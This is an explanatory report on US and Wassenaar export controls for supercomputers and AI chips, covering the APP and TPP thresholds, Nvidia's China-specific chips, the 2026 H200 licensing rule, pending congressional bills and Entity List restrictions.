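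The same British list, in its text of 16 December 2025, still sets the limit for complete computers at 70 WT. The Wassenaar Arrangement had published its newest list on 5 December, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025), and the chair's summary of that year's changes does not mention computers. Members scheduled their next plenary for December 2026. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security still required American exporters to give an APP figure on licence applications for computers in Category 4.

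### The range in which a threshold can work

The reasons for choosing 0.75 WT resemble an argument that three American researchers had made ten years earlier. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart wrote *Building on the Basics* (1995) at Stanford University for the Departments of Commerce and Defense. They argued that a computer threshold makes sense only if it lies between two levels of performance:

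power available without a licence ≤ threshold ≤ power needed for the military task

The lower level is the most computing power that a foreign buyer can get despite the controls, by buying from an uncontrolled supplier, building its own machine or combining parts that need no licence. A threshold below this level makes exporters lose sales and time without limiting the computing power the buyer can get. The upper level is the least computing power needed for a job the government wants to prevent. A threshold above this level lets the buyer legally import a machine powerful enough for that job.

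The lower level depends on how computers are made and sold as well as on how fast they are. Small, cheap machines that thousands of customers buy through dealers are almost impossible to track, while large ones that the manufacturer installs and services are much easier. A customer may also buy a modest machine and add processors later, which makes control harder.

Each new generation of commercial chips raises the lower level, the power that anyone can buy. The upper level for a particular calculation stays the same, or may fall as better programs reduce the computing it needs. If the lower level passes the upper one, no threshold can stop buyers from running that calculation. This had already happened for basic nuclear weapons design, which needs very little computing by modern standards. A government could still justify a limit on the basis of more demanding work, such as predicting how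 an ageing warhead will behave without a live test. Goodman and his colleagues accepted that controls should end once no important task remained above the lower level.

The Clinton administration relied on their study when it relaxed the American limits in 1996. In *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office, the investigative agency of Congress now called the Government Accountability Office, found that the study lacked empirical evidence for its conclusion that these machines had become uncontrollable. It also found that the government had not properly assessed what countries of concern could do with the faster computers. These objections concern missing evidence on both levels and do not refute the idea that a useful threshold must lie between them.

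Two years later, the agency made a different criticism of the controls in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). The United States limited the performance of individual machines, but a country could exceed the limit by linking many machines that each fell below it. The agency also considered MTOPS an outdated measure.

Clusters were a serious problem for the controls, but in 2000 they could not replace every supercomputer. Password guessing runs well on cheap servers with a slow network, but a simulation of an explosion does not. The power available without a licence was therefore higher for some tasks than for others. The designers of APP relied on this difference when they excluded ordinary clusters and focused on machines with special processors and networks. The difference has shrunk as commercial networks have improved. Many AI developers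 now train their largest models on clusters connected by InfiniBand or Ethernet, two of the networks that the 2006 guide left out of the sum.

### Two AI servers compared

A standard building block of these clusters is a server with eight AI chips. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, can perform up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second for matrix multiplication and 34 trillion for other work, according to its data sheet. The newer B300 performs only about 1.2 trillion, according to Matsuoka's figures.

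To rate the servers, an exporter has to decide which weight applies and how many chips to count. The weight is apparently 0.3, because Nvidia's chips process numbers in groups of 32, and a vector processor is defined as having registers that hold 64. The eight chips can read and write each other's memory directly over Nvidia's NVLink connections, which seems to meet the test for shared memory, so the calculation below adds all eight. It uses the highest 64-bit rate, as the rules require, and leaves out the server's conventional processors, which would add a few WT per server.

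H100 server: 8 × 67 × 0.3 = 161 WT

B300 server: 8 × 1.2 × 0.3 = 2.9 WT

| Server with eight chips | APP | Above 70 WT? | 8-bit speed per chip (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 161 WT | Yes | 1,979 |
| B300 | 2.9 WT | No | 5,000 |

The B300 server can do about two and a half times as much of the 8-bit arithmetic that AI developers use as the H100 server, but its APP is less than a fiftieth as high. Exceeding the limit would take 195 B300 chips with shared memory, compared with four H100s. The B200, the chip that came just before the B300, also rates far higher than the B300. Eight B200s, at about 40 trillion 64-bit operations per second each, have an APP of 96 WT. A manufacturer can therefore improve a product for AI and also take it out of the Wassenaar computer entry, without intending to avoid the controls.

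The B300 server would stay below the threshold even if officials gave its chips the weight for vector processors, which would bring its rating to only 8.6 WT. The H100 server's result is less certain because it depends on the shared-memory test. At the lower 64-bit rate of 34 trillion, the server rates 82 WT, which is still above the threshold. But if each chip counts separately, the highest rating is about 20 WT, and the H100 server falls outside the entry too.

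The rating also does not reflect the size of the cluster. A developer could connect 1,250 of the B300 servers with InfiniBand and train a large model on 10,000 chips, and the whole installation would have the same APP as a single server. In the terms of Goodman and his colleagues, a buyer could assemble almost any amount of AI computing from parts below the threshold. Lowering the limit would not help much, because members would have to set it under 3 WT to cover the B300 server, and it would then also cover many ordinary business servers that they raised the limit to release.

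APP is also becoming a less reliable measure of computing power for scientific work. Matsuoka projects that a B300 can perform 135 trillion operations a second in emulated 64-bit matrix multiplication. If those operations counted, the eight-chip server would rate 324 WT instead of 2.9. They almost certainly do not count, because the rating is meant to be independent of software.

The CTP formula, which members abandoned in 2006, would have ranked the two servers correctly for AI. It counted an 8-bit operation as five-twelfths of a 64-bit one, and the exporter used the highest score for any number length. On 8-bit work alone, a B300 would have rated about two and a half times as high as an H100. Its 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster still and absent from the H100, would have widened the gap. Giving credit for short numbers was a defect when they were used mainly for sound and video on cheap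 computers, but most AI computing now uses them.

The Wassenaar list's entry for "neural computers" does not appear to cover Nvidia chips. It applies to devices that imitate neurons and can change the strength and number of the connections between their components in hardware, whereas an Nvidia chip stores a model's parameters as numbers in ordinary memory. Governments that wanted to control AI servers therefore had to write new entries based on the chips inside them. The UK has an entry for computers that contain specified advanced chips. The EU's version, according to National Law Review, uses Total Processing Performance, the measure in the American AI chip rules, which counts low-precision operations.

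## The United States' controls on AI chips

In late August 2022, the United States sent notices to the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD that limited what they could ship to China. On 7 October it issued a rule for the whole industry, which included its first entries for AI chips. *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, summarises the rule. From 21 October, sellers needed a licence to send China the chips in entry 3A090 or the computers in 4A090. BIS presumed denial, but would consider applications case by case if the buyer had its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of friendly countries.

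Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the contract manufacturer TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so BIS added a foreign direct product rule, which extends American control to goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. A chip that is shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai therefore needs an American licence if it meets the tests in 3A090.

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not publish a draft for comment. A year later, it explained that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile components for future supercomputers.

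The military reasons in the rule ranged from nuclear weapons design to jamming, and BIS also cited China's surveillance of its own citizens. In 2023, BIS explained that advanced chips train AI models that can help engineers design better weapons and commanders use them more effectively. This reasoning applies to any large buyer, because a model that a civilian company trains could later go to the armed forces, so BIS chose an item control.

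### The 2022 tests and Nvidia's response

A chip needed a licence under the October 2022 rule only if it met both of these conditions:

speed in trillions of operations a second × bits per operation ≥ 4,800

data rate to and from other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes a second

The data rate was the total in both directions, and it left out traffic between the chip and its memory. The data-rate condition made sense because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A chip for video games can be fast without fast links to other chips.

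Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020, just reached both limits. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia could therefore keep a chip outside the entry by slowing its links, without reducing its computing speed. It did this with the A800 and H800, which it sold in China in place of the A100 and H100.

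| Chip | Speed score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence needed for China in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology study *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the silicon in the versions Nvidia made for China as basically identical to that in the originals. Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit performance, which hardly matters for training AI.

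Slower links make training harder because chips may have to wait for each other's results, but programmers can hide much of the delay by having each chip calculate while data is on its way. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did this on a few thousand H800s, and Del Sozzo and colleagues cite its models as an example of innovation that made up for the restriction. The link test thus required some extra engineering from Chinese developers but did not prevent them from training strong models.

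### Total Processing Performance and the density test

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and rewrote 3A090 around two numbers. The main one is Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second × bits per operation

A multiply-accumulate operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, counts as two, as it does in APP and in manufacturers' advertised speeds. An exporter can therefore usually work from the speed on the data sheet. As with CTP, the highest score applies if the chip works at several lengths. For the H100, the calculation goes as follows:

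16-bit: 989 × 16 = 15,824

8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

64-bit: 67 × 64 = 4,288

Halving the bit length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, so its 16-bit and 8-bit scores are almost the same. Nvidia also advertises speeds about twice as high for tables in which half the numbers are zero, but exporters leave these speeds out of the score.

The other number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only silicon with modern transistor designs, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4.

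The new entry has two tiers, with these thresholds, which Export Compliance Daily also sets out:

| Tier | A chip falls in the tier if it has |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS wanted to cover chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training. The density test also stops a manufacturer from avoiding the controls by dividing a powerful chip into small ones. If Nvidia split the H100 into four chips, each would have an area of about 204 square millimetres and a TPP of 3,958, which is under the 4,800 threshold, and a customer could join them together again. But each chip would still have a density of 19.4, so it would fall in 3A090.a.

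The manufacturer could lower the density by spreading the same circuits over more silicon. To fall outside 3A090.a, each of these four chips would need an area of at least 669 square millimetres, more than three times the original, and would then fall under 3A090.b. To fall outside both, each would need almost 2,500 square millimetres, about three times the largest area that chipmaking machines can print in one piece. Avoiding the controls this way is therefore expensive for moderately fast chips and impossible for faster ones. The density test does not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600.

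Under a new exception called Notified Advanced Computing, a seller could notify BIS before shipping a lower-tier chip to China and go ahead if BIS did not require a licence. BIS also extended the licence requirement beyond China to other countries of concern, partly because buyers there might pass chips on.

Companies and others had sent 43 sets of comments on the October 2022 chip rules. One commenter wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rules, and that smaller companies would refuse lawful sales for fear of breaking them. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS denied that the rules were so hard to follow, though it simplified the calculation. It shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage but still widened the control.

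### What TPP leaves out

The 2023 tiers covered the A800 and H800 because they did arithmetic as fast as the originals. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Tier | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a | 2,000 |
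| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a | 3,350 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a | 4,800 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Neither | 4,000 |

The H20 is just below 2,400 in TPP and just below 3.2 in density. It meets the density limit only because the chip is large; with the same TPP, a chip smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded it. Each H20 uses as much advanced silicon as an H100 but has about 15 per cent of its processing performance.

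TPP does not include memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored data. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, although the H200's memory is more than 40 per cent faster. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100, although it has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP.

Memory speed matters most when a chip runs a finished model. To produce each new token for a single user, the chip has to read all of the model's parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, or 70 gigabytes, bandwidth limits the output as follows:

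H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 = about 48 tokens a second

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = about 57 tokens a second

H200: 4,800 ÷ 70 = about 69 tokens a second

The H20, which needed no licence, is faster than the H100 on this job. Its advantage shrinks when many people use the model at once, because a chip can then read the parameters once and apply them to everyone's next token. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and almost 300 on the H100, ignoring the memory that each conversation takes up. The H20 is far slower for training, which depends mainly on arithmetic. Ten thousand H20s working at 40 per cent of their peak would need about four months to train this model on 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 18 days for as many H100s or H200s.

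The TPP limits therefore restricted training more effectively than they restricted the use of finished models. This gap in the controls grew as developers built models that reason at length before answering, because these models produce many more tokens per question.

### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. It did this without changing the thresholds in 3A090. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, the two features the 2023 tiers had left out. The company disclosed a $5.5 billion charge linked to the restriction, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

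The administration reversed the decision within months, saying in July that it would license H20 sales. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such chips in China. But Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chips.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. JD Supra reports that the government would receive 25 per cent of the sales revenue and that the arrangement also covered AMD's comparable MI325X. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, could still not be sold to China.

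Officials reportedly concluded that selling an older generation could slow China's efforts to replace American chips while the United States kept its lead (Tom's Hardware, *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave a similar reason in public, saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, so allowing its sale was a much larger concession than the one in July.

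### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 stayed in 3A090.a and still needs a licence for export to China. If the chip and the sale meet a set of conditions, BIS now reviews the application case by case instead of presuming denial, but it can still refuse.

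A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well under both limits. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at about 20,900, and has a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second. A B300 has a TPP of at least 40,000 from its 8-bit arithmetic alone, so BIS still presumes that it will deny a licence. The rule corrects one fault of the 2023 tiers by counting memory bandwidth, but it applies this test only to chips that already need a licence.

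Under the volume limit, a company's exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. If American customers had received a million H200s, for example, Nvidia could export up to 500,000. The limit is expressed in chips in the preamble and in TPP in the binding text, which gives the same result for a single model. It applies to each model separately, so it does not cap the total computing power that China can buy.

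Exporters must also certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and that the chips for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for the United States.

Every shipment must pass through an independent laboratory in the United States before export. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial interest in the sale. It checks the chips' TPP, memory and link speed, and may test a representative sample. This protects against a seller shipping faster chips than the licence describes, but it does not show what happens to the chips in China.

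Other conditions deal with that problem. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and list certain remote users, including those in China and Russia. A buyer that rents out computing power needs permission from BIS to give undisclosed users the weights (learned parameters) of models trained on the chips. The rule also left Entity List restrictions in place (Reuters, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*).

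Exporters have to get much of this information from the Chinese buyer. BIS promises to check relevant parts of the certifications routinely, but the rule does not set up inspections in China. American officials had the same problem in the 1970s, when China refused inspections of the Cyber 172. The problem is harder with AI chips, because a buyer can move a server to another building or let a military institute use it over a network.

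### How the government collects its 25 per cent

The United States collects the payment as an import tariff because its Constitution forbids taxes on exports. On 14 January Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced chips from the next day. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) justifies the duty as a way to encourage domestic chip production, and exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs and several other domestic uses. Chips imported only to be sent on to China do not qualify for these exemptions.

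The export rule requires this route. BIS reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States. It still presumes denial for direct shipments from Taiwan to China, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes. An H200 therefore has to enter the United States, where the importer pays the duty and the laboratory tests the chip, before it can go to China. Importers can normally reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out.

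The tariff applies only to chips within two narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The first range, which covers the H200, is a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The second, which covers the MI325X, is a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its memory bandwidth is too low for either range.

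### The performance gap

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated how far the controls put China behind. They compared the total processing performance (TPP) of the B300, the strongest Nvidia chip on the American market in 2025, with that of the best Nvidia chip China could legally import under each version of the policy.

| Policy | Best Nvidia chip for China | TPP | B300's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | H800 | about 15,800 | 3.54 times |
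| October 2023 thresholds | H20 | 2,368 | 23.6 times |
| After the H200 decision | H200 | about 15,800 | 3.54 times |

By this measure, the H200 decision returned the policy to where it stood in 2022. In practice the H200 is better than the H800, because its memory is faster and its links run at 900 gigabytes a second instead of 400. The study also compared TPP per dollar, where the B300's lead fell from 5.16 times over the H20 to 2.57 times over the H200.

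The size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of work. The study's ratios imply a TPP of about 56,000 for the B300, based on its 4-bit arithmetic. Developers use 4-bit numbers mainly to run trained models, and Hopper chips such as the H20, H100 and H200 have no circuits for them. The B300's lead is smaller at 16 bits, which is more relevant to training. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller still, since the B300 reads about 8,000 gigabytes a second.

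| B300's lead over | Highest TPP | 16-bit speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 23.6 times | about 17 times | 2 times |
| H200 | 3.54 times | about 2.5 times | 1.7 times |

The H20 restrictions therefore limited China's ability to train AI models much more than its ability to run them, and the H200 decision removed most of the training gap. The study did not include AMD's MI325X in this comparison. Including it would reduce the B300's lead in TPP to about 2.7 times.

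The gap will widen again if the limit stays fixed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the American lead over a fixed limit would double just as often. Memory bandwidth grew more slowly, doubling in a little over three years.

These ratios compare single chips, and a Chinese company can make up for weaker ones by buying more of them, though this costs more and uses more electricity. The study also assumes that the controls work and that no company outside them sells comparable chips. It expresses doubt that such a gap can last, citing Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which did not stop rival industries from developing in the United States and continental Europe.

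### Licences and deliveries in 2026

Nvidia had largely stopped making Hopper chips when the policy changed. In March 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had licences and orders for several Chinese customers and was restarting production (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*, 2026). By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

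Reports differ on how many chips each company could buy. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, citing Reuters, gives a maximum of 75,000. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* cites a Financial Times figure of 100,000. If all ten companies had the full allowance, the licences would have permitted between 750,000 and a million chips in total.

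Far fewer H200s reached mainland China. Nvidia had delivered none by May, and in mid-July an American trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped. In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, enough to train a large model in a few weeks. By then Beijing was the main obstacle, because it required its own approval for every purchase and wanted companies to use Chinese chips.

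Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. The sales figure cannot include most of the chips in Hong Kong, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 is only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200.

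On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The January rule remains in force, so companies can still apply for licences.

### Bills in Congress

BIS has changed its policy on China several times without a vote in Congress, and lawmakers from both parties now want to limit its freedom to do so. An earlier attempt, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips, but negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

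The main proposal in 2026 is the AI OVERWATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January, despite opposition from the White House and Nvidia, according to MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*. The approved version would revoke existing licences for covered chips and ban further transfers until the administration gave Congress a strategy on AI exports. It would exempt trusted American companies that keep control of their chips abroad and meet security standards.

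Under the House version, the Commerce Department would notify congressional committees at least 30 days before it approved certain licences for later sales, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop a sale that the president wanted. The notice could still deter some approvals by making them public and politically damaging.

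Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The defence bill passed by the House had no comparable provision. Support grew in November after Huang acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. He resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 1 December Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China through diversion, but maintained that the company had obeyed the law.

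Two days later the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act in the final defence bill. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions on remote access. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips abroad, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines.

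BIS already presumes that it will deny licenses to export Blackwell chips to China, and Trump has repeatedly supported keeping the chips out of the country. The ban proposed in Congress would mainly stop him or a later president from trading that restriction away in negotiations. Nvidia argues that tighter limits give Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, a protected home market in which to improve its products. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest case against the bills and argues that it survived the scandal.

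On 4 December Congress had not yet released the final text of the annual defence bill. Both houses still had to pass it and send it to the president, as they have done for decades.

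## Bans on supercomputer projects and named institutions

The thresholds in 3A090 cover AI chips but not most other parts of a supercomputer, such as ordinary server processors, network cards and switches. American companies can usually send these parts to China without a licence, but they need one if the parts are for a Chinese supercomputer or if the buyer is on the Entity List. Both conditions apply to the Shenzhen centre that runs LineShine.

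### The supercomputer end-use rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the supercomputer rule in October 2022, together with its first AI chip entries. It defined a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaFLOPS at 64 bits, or 200 petaFLOPS at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. One petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second. The volume equals that of 400 racks, each 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high, on 6,400 square feet of floor. BIS says the space can include adjacent storeys and empty floor between the racks.

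A seller needs a licence if it knows that a chip or computer covered by certain control-list entries will go into a supercomputer in China. The rule covers building, installing, running and repairing the supercomputer, and making components for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security later extended the rule to Macau and the other countries in Country Group D:5, according to its *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*.

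Some of those entries cover ordinary products. In 2022 BIS expanded one of them, 3A991, to include any chip that performs at least 8 trillion operations a second, according to Wilson Sonsini. That is less than half a per cent of an H100's 8-bit speed. Chips in 3A991 normally need a licence only for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. Another entry, 5A992, covers products with common encryption functions, including many network switches. A Chinese bank can therefore buy such a switch without a licence, but a Chinese supercomputing centre cannot.

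The usual licence exceptions do not apply either. An American company can often replace a faulty chip without a new licence, but not if the chip is for a Chinese supercomputer. BIS presumes denial for Chinese buyers. It presumes approval for buyers headquartered in the United States or a group of friendly countries, unless a Chinese company owns most of the buyer.

Whether these bans apply to a sale depends on what the seller knows. Under American export rules, knowledge includes being aware that a banned use is highly probable. BIS can also remove doubt by telling a company that a particular sale needs a licence. But a distributor that sells network switches to a Chinese reseller may have no idea where they will end up.

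BIS expected the supercomputer rule and related chipmaking controls to produce five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new AI chip entries. Several obvious buyers were already on the Entity List, and few sellers would apply for a licence that BIS had said it would probably refuse.

### How many AI chips make a supercomputer

The number of chips that meets the definition depends on which of the two limits the cluster reaches first. Nvidia's published figure for the B300 is about 75 trillion 32-bit operations a second, far more than its 1.2 trillion at 64 bits. The limits, in trillions of operations a second, are 100,000 and 200,000:

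64-bit: 100,000 ÷ 1.2 = about 83,000 chips

32-bit: 200,000 ÷ 75 = about 2,670 chips

| Chip | 64-bit speed (trillion a second) | 32-bit speed (trillion a second) | Chips needed | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 67 | 67 | 1,493 | 187 |
| B200 | 40 | 75 | 2,500 | 313 |
| B300 | 1.2 | 75 | 2,667 | 334 |
| H20 | 1 | 44 | 4,546 | 569 |

All of these clusters would fit into 400 racks, even with only two servers per rack. The table leaves out TF32, an Nvidia format that takes up 32 bits in memory but uses only 19 of them in calculations. If officials counted it as 32-bit arithmetic, about 400 H100s would be enough.

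These are small clusters by the standards of AI companies. A training run that takes about 18 days on 10,000 H100s would take about four months on 1,493. The rule therefore covers most serious AI training clusters as well as machines for physics.

BIS now licenses H200s, and ByteDance received 10,000 of them in August 2026. Their combined peak is 670 petaFLOPS, so if the company linked them in one hall, they would have more than six times the computing power needed to meet the definition. As the rule is worded, the American switches and server processors used with them would then need licences too.

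American rules define a system as a combination of parts that "operate together to perform a function", so the chips in a supercomputer have to work together. A company that rents out thousands of separate servers in a data centre could argue that it does not run a supercomputer, though it may be able to link the same servers for one large job the next day.

The 32-bit limit covers chips such as the B300 and H20, which have almost no 64-bit circuits. But the definition has no limit for 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a cluster of chips that did only low-precision work could train large AI models without meeting the definition.

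A builder could also stay below the limit by spreading the machine out. LineShine has a peak of 2.7 exaFLOPS and occupies about 333 square metres, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) by Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist and co-founder of the TOP500 list. To keep every 41,600 cubic feet below 100 petaFLOPS, LineShine's owners would have to spread it over at least 27 times that volume. On one storey, this would take about 16,000 square metres, more than two football pitches, and the longer cables would slow communication between processors.

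The definition nearly describes Sunway TaihuLight, the Chinese machine that ranked first in the TOP500 in 2016. It had a peak of 125 petaFLOPS and occupied 605 square metres, or about 6,500 square feet. Few machines were that fast when BIS wrote the rule, and few conventional supercomputers are now. Only 27 machines on the November 2026 list reached 100 petaFLOPS in the 64-bit test, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

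### Listed buyers and foreign factories

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations go on the Entity List. It can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. To add one, the officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or is likely to do so, but they do not have to publish those facts.

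The Entity List covers far more goods than the supercomputer rule. For the organisations in this section, it applies to every item under American export jurisdiction, including cooling pumps and screws. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer, told The Wire China, a business magazine, that the answer for anything made in or shipped from the United States is "license required, license denied". Companies in China can still legally sell listed universities certain Nvidia products made outside the United States, if the products are slow enough and contain little controlled American content.

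Listing companies by name also gives people a reason to start new ones. Former executives of Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, founded the server company Nettrix in 2019, the year the United States listed Sugon. BIS did not list Nettrix until 2025, when it accused the company of developing supercomputers and providing Sugon with significant manufacturing capacity.

In September 2025 BIS tried to address part of this problem by extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Six weeks later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026, unless it extended the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The ownership test might not have covered Nettrix, because former executives can found a company without their old employer owning any of it.

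The military end-user rule covers buyers that the committee has not put on the Entity List. It applies to the armed forces of China and several other countries, and to any organisation there whose work supports military purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names some military end users in a supplement to its regulations, *Part 744 Control Policy End User and End Use Based*, but an organisation can count as one without being named. For China, the rule is limited to a fixed list of items. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* reproduces the list, which includes large shipments of depleted uranium and many ordinary chips and computers.

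Until 2022 these rules did little to stop a foreign factory from making a chip to a Chinese customer's own design. TSMC in Taiwan made the chips for Phytium, a Tianjin company that designs server processors. After BIS listed Phytium in April 2021, American sellers needed a licence to supply it, but a chip made in Taiwan was generally outside American jurisdiction unless controlled American content made up more than a quarter of its value. TSMC reportedly stopped taking new orders from Phytium anyway.

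In October 2022 BIS applied a special foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, whose entries it marked with "footnote 4". They include seven national supercomputing centres, Phytium, and the university that built the Tianhe supercomputers. BIS explained that ordinary export controls would miss many supercomputer parts because they are made outside the United States, even though they depend on American technology.

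Two tests would determine whether a Taiwanese foundry needed an American licence to make a new processor for Phytium today. First, the chip or the factory's essential equipment must be the direct product of certain American technology or software. Leading foundries all use American machines, so an advanced processor would meet this test. Second, the foundry must know that a footnote 4 organisation is involved, for example as the buyer or the final user. Phytium would be the buyer, so the foundry would need a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

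Phytium could try to order chips through an unlisted company, but two other foreign direct product rules might still apply. One covers parts that the foundry knows are for a Chinese supercomputer. The other covers any chip above the 3A090 thresholds that the foundry knows is going to China, whoever ordered it.

LineShine's processor, the LX2, would fall under this last rule. Dongarra gives a speed of 1,920 trillion 8-bit operations a second for a node with two LX2s, or 960 trillion per processor. Each LX2 therefore has a TPP of 7,680, well above the 4,800 threshold. The LX2 is a general-purpose processor, not a GPU, but the thresholds apply to both.

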